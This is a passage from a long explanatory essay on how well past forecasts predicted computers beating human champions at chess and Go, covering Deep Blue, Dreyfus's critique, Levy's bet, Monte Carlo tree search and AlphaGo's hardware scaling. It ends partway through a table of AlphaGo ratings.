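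There is good evidence that software mattered. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a modern chess program, slowed to the speed of a 1994 home computer, played at Kasparov's level. Such a computer would have examined a few thousand positions per second, while Deep Blue examined tens of thousands of times as many.

This mixing of hardware and software progress does little harm when forecasting only a date, as long as both keep improving at their old rates. It matters a great deal when predicting the effect of a sudden thousandfold increase in speed, because the software won't gain fifteen years of improvement at the same time.

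### From Deep Thought to Deep Blue

Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University built in the late 1980s, is a fair test of the method. It beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a major tournament in 1988. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gives its US rating as 2552 and its speed as 750,000 positions per second. The paper's figures imply that Kasparov's record rating was about 2900 on the same scale, so Deep Thought had to gain about 350 points to match it.

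How many doublings is that? Newborn's rule gives 100 points for each. The Deep Blue team later planned its hardware on the assumption that ten times the speed adds 200 points, which is 60 per doubling. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, a passage on how strong a machine could become within five years of 1990, extended Ken Thompson's flattening curve and got about 40 points per doubling for ratings above 2500. Starting from 1989, these are the dates for reaching 2900:

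| Points per doubling | Doublings needed | If speed doubles every 18 months | If speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1994 | 1992 |
| 60 | 5.8 | 1998 | 1995 |
| 40 | 8.7 | 2002 | 1998 |

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, as was commonly assumed, the three estimates span eight years, with the true date near the middle. Deep Thought's starting rating adds more uncertainty because it rested on few games. At 60 points per doubling, a 100-point error in that rating moves the predicted date by two and a half years.

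The middle estimate missed by only a year, but partly because two errors cancelled out. Speed rose from 750,000 positions per second to 200 million, an increase of about 267 times, or eight doublings in eight years. Doubling every 18 months would have increased it only fortyfold. But if Deep Blue had just about reached a rating of 2900, it had gained only about 43 points per doubling, even if the whole gain came from speed.

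The extra speed came from custom chips and IBM's money. Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed a chip that only generated chess moves, ten times as fast as Hitech's array of 64 chips. The students built their first machine around it with parts worth no more than $1,000, and Deep Thought began with about $5,000 from Hsu's adviser. By the summer of 1990, three of the team had moved to IBM, where they planned a machine with 1,000 improved chips. Deep Blue ended up with 480 specialised processors, compared with Deep Thought's two. After accounting for time lost in coordinating the processors, the speed of each rose only from about 375,000 positions per second to about 417,000, so almost all the gain came from using 240 times as many. Nobody could have predicted this gain from the speed of ordinary computers, because it depended on whether a company would pay for it.

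Hsu and colleagues did know about the plans for the new machine, and they were much too optimistic. They expected it to search a billion positions per second and play its first game in 1992. A thousandfold increase in speed allows a search nearly four plies deeper, which at 200 points per ply adds almost 800 points to Deep Thought's 2600 level. They forecast a rating of 3400 "if the observed relation between processing speed and playing strength holds", and thought the machine might beat Kasparov as early as 1992.

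Five years after the hoped-for date, Deep Blue had only a fifth of the planned speed, and the predicted relation between speed and strength did not hold either. At the predicted rate of about 80 points per doubling, eight doublings should have raised the machine's rating to about 3240. A player rated that far above Kasparov would expect to score more than 5 points out of 6 against him. Deep Blue scored 3½, after scoring only 2 out of 6 the year before. Robinson's passage gave a more realistic estimate of how much speed improves play, but its hardware forecast was even more optimistic, at 3.75 billion positions per second within five years. Its predicted rating of near 3000 was about right for Deep Blue, but it assumed a speed 19 times Deep Blue's.

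Some of the final improvement had little to do with speed. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, note that Deep Blue's speed only doubled between its two matches with Kasparov. They estimate its branching factor at four or five, so the doubling added less than half a ply of search depth. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched saw a qualitative change in its play, which Simon and Seirawan credit mostly to better chess knowledge. Two six-game matches are too few to show how much speed and knowledge each contributed, but if Simon and Seirawan are right, speed alone added less than 43 points per doubling.

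### Extending the yearly trend

A forecaster can avoid these difficulties by ignoring the causes of progress and counting rating points per year. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* did this with two ratings, about 1440 for the best program in 1966 and 2405 for Hitech in 1988. The gain was about 45 points a year, and the Hitech team wrote that at this pace a computer would be world champion by 1998. Ten more years at 45 points give 2855, a little above Kasparov's eventual peak on the international scale. The forecast date was one year too late. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, later plotted the whole history and found a steady climb from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, about 46 points a year.

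David Levy, the chess master who had bet against computers in 1968, tried the same approach in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986). Accounts differ on the date he predicted. In an online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), Jay Whitley cited a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn, according to which Levy's graph of ratings from 1967 to 1985 pointed to 1994. Levy wrote in *The Games Computers Play* (HuffPost UK, 2016) that he had predicted 1997 in the 1986 article.

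The earlier account deserves more weight, because it came from a book that Levy had co-written and nobody yet knew the answer. Levy also gave the year 2014 when organisers polled experts in Edmonton in 1989, which fits badly with any firm belief in the 1997 date. But the dates in the two accounts are closer than they seem. At 45 points a year, three years amount to 135 points, and converting the champion's rating from the international scale to the American one could account for much of that.

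After Deep Blue's victory, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions and compared them with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and one on rating gained per year. He concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, a more cautious judgement than the match result might suggest.

The people who best knew the programs' weaknesses often moved away from the trend as the predicted date approached. Regan recounts that in 1990 Hans Berliner of the Hitech team and his colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". That conclusion doesn't strictly contradict the Hitech forecast of 1998, since the yearly trend included gains in knowledge, and Deep Blue's builders did add knowledge. But it would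 have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast about chess machines.

Robert Hyatt, whose program Cray Blitz had won two world computer championships, predicted the year 2000 in the Edmonton poll. By March 1993, four years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he had changed his estimate to 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years puzzling over isolated passed pawns, which have no enemy pawns in their way and no friendly pawns beside them. His program couldn't search far enough ahead to tell whether such a pawn would win the game or be lost. Hyatt could usually tell at a glance, and he doubted that any program would beat Kasparov until it had better knowledge of this kind.

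## The belief that expert play requires human understanding

Hyatt's doubts about a computer beating Kasparov rested on an argument that critics of computer chess had used since the 1960s:

1. Expert chess players choose their moves mainly by judgment and by recognising familiar patterns.
2. Programs lack this judgment.
3. Nobody can play at expert level without it.
4. So programs will stall below expert level until someone gives them something like human judgment.

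Good evidence supports the first step. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes de Groot's 1938 finding that masters and grandmasters looked at no more possibilities than the players just below them, but looked at better ones. Decades later, the psychologist Neil Charness followed one player for nine years, from weak amateur to leading Canadian master. By the end, the player analysed positions no more extensively than at the start, and had improved by learning more about chess. The second step was also true of programs for a long time.

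The third step is the weak one, because all the evidence that good play requires judgment came from people, and it doesn't show that a machine needs judgment too. People examine perhaps fifty or a hundred positions before a move, so they have to choose them well. Deep Blue examined tens of billions, so it made little difference if nearly all of them were pointless.

### What Dreyfus claimed

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the argument its best-known form. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, discussed a chess player thinking aloud. The player noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked out, move by move, how to win it. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working out the moves "counting out". He argued that a player zeroes in because the whole board makes one area look promising, before any counting starts.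 In his view, programs could only count out, and chess has too many continuations for that to go far.

He also saw a problem with evaluation functions. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is coming, and some of those things depend on which pieces are in danger. A programmer can leave some of these factors out, which makes the program's play crude, or try to include them all, which makes the definition circular. Human players avoid this problem because they make their idea of danger only as precise as the position requires.

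Dreyfus's remarks about computer chess described the programs of his time, though they are popularly retold as a claim that no computer would ever play good chess, or even beat a ten-year-old. He did lose to a program himself in 1967, MacHack, written by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traced the ten-year-old to a sentence about a single game in 1960, which a child had won against an early program. The remark "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess" described the field in 1965. In the paper containing that remark, Dreyfus also wrote that for a formal game like chess the obstacle was only practical, since a computer could in principle calculate everything.

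Dreyfus's critics had some grounds, though. The paper lists chess and Go as "uncomputable games" and concludes that the boundary of what AI could do "is near". In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus went further, writing that MacHack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect from the limitations of digital computers. He left open how far such programs might still go, but he clearly expected stagnation. He put the best programs at Class C. Within about five years, Chess 4.5 had won a Class B tournament section and its successor had reached Class A.

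Martin and Williams suggest that Dreyfus called chess uncomputable because he saw only three ways to program it. A computer could trace the whole game tree, which is impossible in practice. It could use a mathematical shortcut like the one for nim, a game of removing matchsticks from rows, in which a short calculation gives a winning move whenever one exists. Or it could use experts' rules of thumb, which have exceptions that only an expert recognises. This is a reasonable argument that computers can't solve chess, but a weak argument that they can't beat the world champion.

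Dreyfus noted in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared programs that used human-like rules of thumb with programs that didn't, in fields including checkers, logic and chess, the programs without them had done as well or better. He took this as a sign that human thinking resists programming, but it also suggested that programs might not need human thinking.

### Levy's bet and his change of mind

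David Levy's bet began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, where he beat John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in a casual game. McCarthy replied that a program could beat Levy within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls offering to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary. He had easily beaten a program a few weeks earlier and thought McCarthy had no idea "how difficult it is to play chess". Seymour Papert of MIT, who joined the bet later, at first wanted to give the computers only five years. The stakes eventually rose to £1,250.

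Levy won in 1978, beating Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½ in Toronto, as the Chessprogramming wiki records. But he had made a much bolder forecast in 1973, when he pointed to a lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades and speculated that no program would become an International Master before the end of the century. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him adding that the idea of an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book".

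The remark about the title is hard to score, because the World Chess Federation did not give titles to computers. But programs passed that level of playing strength more than ten years before Levy's date. Levy was an International Master himself, and Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence* lists his 4–0 win against Cray Blitz in 1984 and his 4–0 loss to Deep Thought in 1989.

Levy's stated reason was true, or nearly so, but it misled him because chess programs could become stronger without a conceptual breakthrough. They improved through faster computers and many small refinements. He later credited the refinements mainly to programmers exchanging ideas at their annual tournaments.

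By 1979 Levy had changed his mind, and he told *Omni* magazine that a computer was sure to become a "terrifyingly good world champion", but he still didn't think that programs understood chess. In the same interview he described how the former world champion Mikhail Tal once moved his king towards the centre because it might be useful there much later, and won the endgame by a single move. Levy said that a search of ten or even twenty moves could not have found that king move. He also explained how he had beaten Chess 4.5 in 1977. He knew it would trade knights to give him an isolated rook's pawn, because its programmers had marked such pawns as a weakness, but in that opening the pawn hardly mattered and the trade helped him.

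He now thought that computers would win anyway, by "sheer force of computer power". He accepted the first two steps of the argument, but dropping the third reversed his forecast. He was much less accurate about speed, expecting computers to become a hundred thousand to a million times faster within a decade. Chess 4.7 examined about 3,000 positions per second. Deep Thought was only about 250 times as fast when it beat him, and even Deep Blue was only about 67,000 times as fast.

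### Chess as a test of the whole mind

Some people went further and thought that world-class chess would require general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. He imagined that it might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

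Kasparov drew a different conclusion from the same premise. After beating Deep Thought in both games of a short match in 1989, he said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays. "That's impossible," he added, according to Hoekenga. Little in his experience suggested otherwise. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he played 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and won every game. By 2010, contrary to his 1989 statement, he thought it had always been "just a matter of time" before machines overtook people.

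The same premise misled optimists. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, hoped to discover the rules of thumb that masters use and build them into a program. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, spent years on a similar project in Moscow. He wanted his program to search very selectively, using criteria drawn from his own understanding of the game.

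The journalist Friedel visited the project with Ken Thompson in 1982 but saw neither the computer nor the program (Friedel, 2020). The team explained how its method found a famous bishop sacrifice that Botvinnik had played in 1938. Thompson then showed them a position from 1913 in which Alexander Alekhine, a future champion, had sacrificed his queen to force mate. Friedel had quietly removed one white pawn, without which the sacrifice loses. Botvinnik saw the problem, but his team worked through the position on paper and announced that their program would definitely find the winning sacrifice in under two minutes. One visitor's story is weak evidence about a long project, but Botvinnik's program never became a serious competitor. He understood chess better than almost anyone, yet he could not turn that understanding into rules a computer could use.

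### Hyatt's passed pawns

Hyatt was judging his own program, and he knew exactly where it went wrong. In an online discussion in March 1993 that included Phelps and Whitley, he described a tournament game his program had played two weeks earlier. From a solid position, it created an isolated passed pawn, which it scored as a clear gain. It then tied up its pieces defending the pawn and was lucky to draw. In other games, the same kind of pawn had won. He had also seen a program that gave a large bonus for a rook on the seventh rank, where it usually attacks pawns. The program kept its rook there until too late, even though there were no pawns to attack and it needed the rook elsewhere.

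These observations were accurate, and they persuaded him to move his forecast to 2010–2020. Yet two days later he wrote in the same discussion that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 rating points above the best programs. At the Hitech team's rate of about 45 points a year, programs would close that gap in 4.4 to 6.7 years. That meant between the summer of 1997 and the end of 1999, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997.

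Hyatt was wrong partly because he counted the same weakness twice. A program's rating already reflects all its weaknesses, so he should not have treated the misjudging of passed pawns as a further reason for delay. Programs had come within 300 points of Kasparov despite this weakness, because passed pawns decide only some games and accurate calculation wins many others.

Identifying a fault also doesn't show how soon it will be overcome. Hyatt had failed to fix it for two years, so a solution seemed far away to him, but this assumed that someone had to fix the fault directly. He wrote that search was already good enough and that programs now needed better knowledge. This placed all the remaining difficulty in knowledge, where he was stuck, and none in search, where computers were rapidly getting faster. He did say that Deep Blue's tactics would be "nearly overwhelming" if it reached 14 plies,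 but he doubted that it would.

Not every insider made this error. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building the faster machine, had predicted 1994 in the 1989 Edmonton poll. He was three years too early, while Hyatt's revised range was 13 to 23 years too late.

### How search replaces judgment

Suppose White has a pawn four squares from promotion, and only Black's king can stop it. An experienced player imagines a square on the board with the pawn's path as one side. If it is Black's turn and the king can step into the square, it will catch the pawn. A program can get the answer without this rule by searching far enough ahead. With White to move, the pawn promotes on the seventh ply, and Black's king may be able to capture the new queen on the eighth. An eight-ply search therefore lets the program settle the matter by counting the pieces, while a six-ply search ends before the pawn promotes, so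 the program has to estimate the pawn's value.

Much of what players call judgment is a prediction of what would happen if the game went on. Each extra ply of search lets a program calculate some of this directly, which leaves less for its evaluation function to estimate. This also weakens Dreyfus's argument about danger, because a program doesn't need a complete definition of danger if it can play out the captures and check which pieces are left.

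A program that searches too shallowly can look stupid. In the *Omni* interview, Levy described a program that was about to lose a knight and gave up a pawn to delay the loss. The knight was still doomed, but its capture now lay beyond the depth of the search, so the program scored the position as if the knight were safe. Programmers call this the horizon effect. A deeper search fixes each particular case, but the program can still make the same mistake about losses beyond the new depth.

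With enough search depth, a program's play can look like understanding. Hoekenga recounts that in the second game of the 1997 match, the pawns were blocking each other, in a kind of position that usually favoured people. Kasparov offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take. Deep Blue declined it and continued its attack, and he was so shaken that he later suggested a human had intervened. According to Friedel, a chess program on an Android phone now plays Botvinnik's bishop sacrifice in less than a second, though today's programs also evaluate positions much better than those of 1982 did.

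The pawns in Hyatt's example were harder for search than the pawn race, because other pieces could attack and defend them for many moves. But Deep Blue could win by misjudging fewer important positions than its opponent, so its search didn't have to settle every such case.

### How much knowledge did Deep Blue need?

Researchers had argued for years over whether to focus on search or on chess knowledge. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) presents several positions from a conference panel, including that of Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook checkers project. Schaeffer expected existing methods to be inadequate against the world champion "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was easy to set up a position that a program would completely misunderstand, even on a machine a thousand times as fast. Six years later, a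 machine about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought beat Kasparov. Schaeffer may well have been right about the positions, but Kasparov had to reach one during a game, against an opponent that was also making threats.

In Hsu's experience, however, strong players had repeatedly adjusted Deep Thought's evaluation function without improving it much, and had sometimes made it worse. He proposed that experts should only name the features that matter, such as isolated pawns, and that statistics from high-quality games should largely determine how much each one counts.

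Deep Blue still had a good deal of human help. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked with its programmers, and the machine stored 700,000 grandmaster games. Martin and Williams explain that when a position had occurred in one of these games, Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen and won with. Sometimes it played such a move without searching. They think this was a way of using human judgment that Dreyfus had overlooked, since the players never had to put their knowledge into rules. The stored games mattered most early on, because later positions seldom repeat old ones. Nobody knows whether Deep Blue would have won without this help, so its victory does not prove that search alone was enough.

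The sceptics also have a strong record on dates. Simon and Newell were wrong by thirty years, and everyone who bet against Levy lost. Even people who trusted the trend could be too early. Steven Edwards, another contributor to the 1993 discussion, had won $50 by betting that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He then bet double or nothing that a computer would reach world champion level by the end of 1995, and missed by less than two years. While the gap was large, "programs don't understand chess" was a good reason to bet against a computer over the next ten years, but a poor one over the next thirty.

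Dreyfus was also right in 1965 that a player who could zero in on part of the board and leave the counting to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". Kasparov reports that in a 2005 tournament open to teams of humans and computers, strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer. Two amateurs with three computers won the event.

Deep Blue could only play chess. Kasparov compared its intelligence to an alarm clock's, and *Deep Blue--Part III* (Price, 1998) reports that Hsu did not consider it intelligent either. These points are a fair reply to anyone who saw the match as proof that machines could think. But the forecasts were still wrong, because Hofstadter and Kasparov had both ruled out a machine that could win at chess without general intelligence.

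### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* draws a general claim from the history of computer chess. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later the program stops improving, and the added knowledge can even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from using search or learning on a much larger scale. Sutton found this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that it recurs because researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, adding knowledge would often be the quickest way to improve a program, but computing power grows so fast that the advantage soon disappears.

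Dreyfus had noticed part of this pattern nearly fifty years earlier. In his 1972 book, he wrote that adding more and more chess knowledge to a program "finally bogs down in too many ad hoc subroutines". He concluded that programs would stall, whereas Sutton concluded that programmers should stop adding the knowledge.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. For example, people design image-recognition networks to identify an object wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's essay allows for a few general ideas of this kind, so the disagreement is partly about how much human design counts as "general". Brooks also pointed to the enormous cost of the computing and data. The data also make it harder to separate computation from human expertise, because learning from 700,000 grandmaster games depends on both.

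Chess may also be an unusually favourable example. Its rules are exact and both players see the whole board, so a computer can work out the position that any line of play will produce. Dreyfus contrasted this with betting on horses, where the result might depend on an allergy or a jockey's quarrel with the owner. Nobody can list everything that might matter, so search alone is little use. Sutton's examples from speech and vision, where the rules are not exact either, suggest that learning can succeed where search cannot, but he chose them after the results were known. A fair test would also have to count the problems on which researchers added computation and made no progress.

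The essay's larger drawback for a forecaster is that it gives no dates. It suggests which methods will win "in the long run", but someone who fully accepted its argument in 1993 would still have needed Hyatt's rating gap and the yearly trend to choose between 1997 and 2015.

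## How Go programs beat the forecasts by changing method

Chess programs gained strength from faster computers almost from the start, but for a long time Go programs did not. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power had little effect on them from about 2000 to 2006. The calculation that worked for chess was to divide the rating gap between programs and the best humans by the points that faster hardware added each year. In Go, where hardware added almost no points, the same calculation would have implied that programs would never catch up. They caught up about ten years later, after programmers had twice changed how the programs worked.

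Amateur Go players start at about 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own dan grades, which are much closer together in strength. A weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts. Each of these handicap stones makes up for a difference of roughly one amateur rank, so Go players measure progress in stones.

### Hand-built knowledge

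In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that to make a computer play reasonable Go, someone would have to "formalise the principles of good strategy" or "design a learning programme" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Computer Go*). For forty years most programmers tried to formalise the principles.

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. It estimated territory with an influence function, in which each stone raises or lowers the scores of nearby points, depending on its color. Later programs added stored patterns and rules about which groups of stones were safe. At the end of 1997, three young Taiwanese players training to become professionals each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an 11-stone handicap. Handtalk beat two of them, which suggests a strength of about 6 kyu, the level of an ordinary club player.

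The programs did improve. Until 2000 a yearly competition offered prizes to programs that could beat such trainees with smaller and smaller handicaps. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* puts the average gain at a bit under one stone a year, although the record handicap once fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and at another time did not change for three years. The Go programmer Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, recalls that progress up to 2006 went at "a snail's pace".

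Faster computers helped so little because a deeper search only led these programs to more positions that they could not judge.

### Playing the game out at random

Monte Carlo tree search removed the need for an evaluation function because it scores only finished games, which takes no judgment. The French computer scientist Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006 while developing a program called Crazy Stone. To judge a position, the program plays thousands of games from it to the end, with random moves for both sides, and records who wins. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) give the example of a program that wins 73% of its random games after move A and 54% after move B, and so rates A higher.

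The program also builds a tree as it goes. In each round it:

1. follows the tree from the current position to one at the edge;
2. plays a random game from there;
3. adds the result to the record of every position it passed through;
4. adds one new position to the tree.

The program mostly follows moves that have done well, but it sometimes explores moves it has tried in only a few games, in case a good move lost its early games by chance. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most wins rather than the highest win percentage, because a percentage based on few games is unreliable. A move that won 7 of 10 games has a 70% win rate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, while one that won 65,000 of 100,000 has a 65% win rate with a standard error of about 0.15 points.

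The search is selective, Shannon's type B, because the tree grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. Unlike the earlier Go programs, it makes good use of a faster computer. Playing more random games reduces errors and deepens the tree, and many processors can share the work. Grace reports experiments in which doubling the computation added about 100 rating points, with smaller gains at higher levels. With a 100-point gain, a program would win about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power.

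The older programs lost their lead almost at once. According to the University of Alberta's list of Computer Olympiad winners, GNU Go, a program of the older kind, won the gold medal on the full-sized board in 2006. A year later, two Monte Carlo programs, MoGo and Crazy Stone, finished ahead of it. In August 2009, the Monte Carlo program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on a small 9 × 9 board. A forecaster using the years before 2006 could not have predicted this, because the number of points Go programs gained per doubling had changed.

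But if only one exact sequence of moves saves a group of stones, random games will rarely include it, and the program will count the group as lost. Programmers therefore made the moves less random by adding small patterns and obvious replies. By 2014, Crazy Stone could beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap, but Schaeffer and colleagues noted that progress had slowed over the previous few years.

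### Learning to propose moves and judge positions

Late in 2014 programmers began to try deep neural networks, which had recently transformed image recognition. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained one on professional games, and it won 86% of its games against GNU Go without looking ahead.

One of AlphaGo's two main networks, the policy network, proposed moves. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44%. They then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that played 100,000 random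 games before each move.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position, a judgment that nobody had managed to program by hand. The first version mostly memorised its training games, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and took a single position from each. Training on these positions brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

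AlphaGo combined both networks with Monte Carlo tree search. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1. After seven visits to the first and one to the second, their bonuses are equal (0.4/8 and 0.1/2), so the search picks the move with the better average result. To evaluate a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played from there to the end.

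Tests on a single machine show how much each part contributed. With quick playouts and no networks, the program had a rating of 1457. Adding the policy network raised it to 2416, and then adding the value network raised it to 2890. Fan Hui, the European champion, had a rating of 2908 on the same scale. The networks ran on graphics processors that the version without them left idle, so some of the gain came from extra computation. But at 100 points per doubling of computing power, the full gain of 1,433 points would take more than 14 doublings, or about 20,000 times as much.

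### Hsu's date and Hsu's method

In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu predicted in IEEE Spectrum that a world-champion Go machine could be built within ten years using Deep Blue's method. His pruning calculations showed that Go's huge game tree was less of an obstacle than it looked. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017.

His plan required a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. A single modern chip could be more than 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, and a machine with 480 of them would gain at least another factor of 100. Ten years of chip improvements would supply the remaining factor of 100. Since pruning would let a machine of Deep Blue's speed look 12 plies ahead in Go, all the extra speed could go into evaluation. At each position where its search stopped, the machine could examine up to a million further positions to decide which stones would survive.

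That would be enough only if the program could reuse its work. Hsu proposed storing the outcome of each local fight and the points it depended on, then recalculating it only when a stone landed on one of those points. Nobody had made this technique work at the scale his forecast required, and in chess it had saved no time overall, because the bookkeeping took as much time as it saved. He expected it to do better in Go, where fights often stay in one part of the board. Without it, ten groups affecting one another could multiply the work by a million to the tenth power, which no conceivable computer could handle.

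Hsu had planned to search 100 trillion moves per second, but the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee studied only about 100,000, according to Okun's report from the Ke Jie match. Yet Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, with chips 100 times better and 75 times as many processors. The estimate is rough because they assumed that every modern chip, whatever its type, contained 16 processors like Deep Blue's, and the true number may be much larger. If the estimate is about right, AlphaGo spent some 15 million times as much computation on each position as Deep Blue did.

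Hsu drew the wrong lesson from the history of chess. He compared the Go programmers who belittled brute force to the chess experts of the 1960s, who had clung to selective search until full-width search overtook them, but selective search won in Go. He also doubted that Monte Carlo methods would "play a significant role" in beating the best players, but AlphaGo was built around one.

Luck probably explains part of his date's accuracy, since "within ten years" is a round number and he had been three years too early about chess. But he was right that a well-funded project would soon have vastly more computation than existing Go programs used, whatever method it chose. The growth in computing that he expected to make his search possible also made large neural networks practical. A forecast based on hardware can be right even if it is wrong about the method, provided that several methods could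 use the same hardware.

### Two cautious forecasts from 2014

In March 2014 a reporter asked Coulom when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Wired published the interview that May (American Go E-Journal, *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”*, 2014), and AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 17 months later.

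Coulom's estimate looks poor now, but it fits the progress of his own program, Crazy Stone. The program reached 5 dan on KGS, a popular Go server, in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014, a gain of one rank in 26 months. It still needed a handicap of about four stones against a top professional. Gaining four more ranks at that pace would have taken until late 2022. Coulom may have been extrapolating a recent slowdown, which ended when neural networks arrived a few months later.

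Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that year that programs would "eventually perform as well as Go's human grand masters". They gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast. They expected the improvement to come from adding a little more knowledge of the game to Monte Carlo search, and did not mention neural networks. In the online version, IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, Schaeffer said a win over the grand masters might come soon, although ten years earlier he had not expected one in his lifetime.

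David Levy had changed his mind about chess in time, but his forecast for Go was much less accurate. He told HuffPost UK readers in 2016 that he had long predicted Go programs would reach world-champion level around 2035.

### Counting stones

A forecaster in 2012 could have ignored method and extrapolated from the gap in handicap stones. Yoji Ojima's program Zen was then about 5 dan on the KGS Go server. In Grace's data, it had gained close to one rank a year since 2009. In 2012 it also beat Takemiya Masaki, a 61-year-old former champion, first with five handicap stones and then with four. If the best players were a little less than five stones ahead, Zen would catch them by about 2017 at one rank a year.

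The answer is sensitive to both numbers. Starting from the middle of 2012:

| Gap to the best players | 1 stone a year | ¾ stone a year | ½ stone a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stones | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 5 stones | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |
| 6 stones | 2018 | 2020 | 2024 |

Even the slowest case gives 2024, about a decade before Levy's date and more than seventy years before the end of Piet Hut's hundred years. It is also earlier than most of the answers computer scientists gave in a show of hands at a 2012 celebration of Alan Turing's centenary. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, made such an extrapolation in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years, which was about a year too early.

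The stone count worked partly because programs improved at roughly the same rate before and after a complete change of method. They gained a bit under a stone a year in the 1990s with hand-built knowledge, and about a stone a year after 2006 with Monte Carlo search. Nothing guaranteed that a third method would arrive in time to sustain that rate, and between 2012 and 2014 none seemed to have arrived.

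### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Many observers saw AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui as a sudden break with earlier progress, while others saw it as a continuation of the old trend with far more money. In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, a Go player who posts as Uberdude described the win as "DeepMind's helicopter airlift onto the summit of the Go AI mountain".

Comparing AlphaGo with other programs of 2015 gives the strongest case for a break. In DeepMind's own tournament, AlphaGo on a single machine had a rating of 2890 and Crazy Stone had 1929. A rank on KGS is about 230 points, so the difference is roughly four ranks. That is four years of progress at the old rate of one rank a year, or nine years at Crazy Stone's recent pace.

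The case for spending starts with the hardware. For the Fan Hui match, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Some computer Go events of the time used laptops. The team also tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move:

| Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
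| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

AlphaGo was only about 250 points ahead of Crazy Stone with one graphics processor, but 800 points ahead with two, even though Crazy Stone had five seconds per move. Moving from a single machine to the cluster used against Fan Hui added another 250 points, or around 200 according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The cluster supplied about a fifth of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone.

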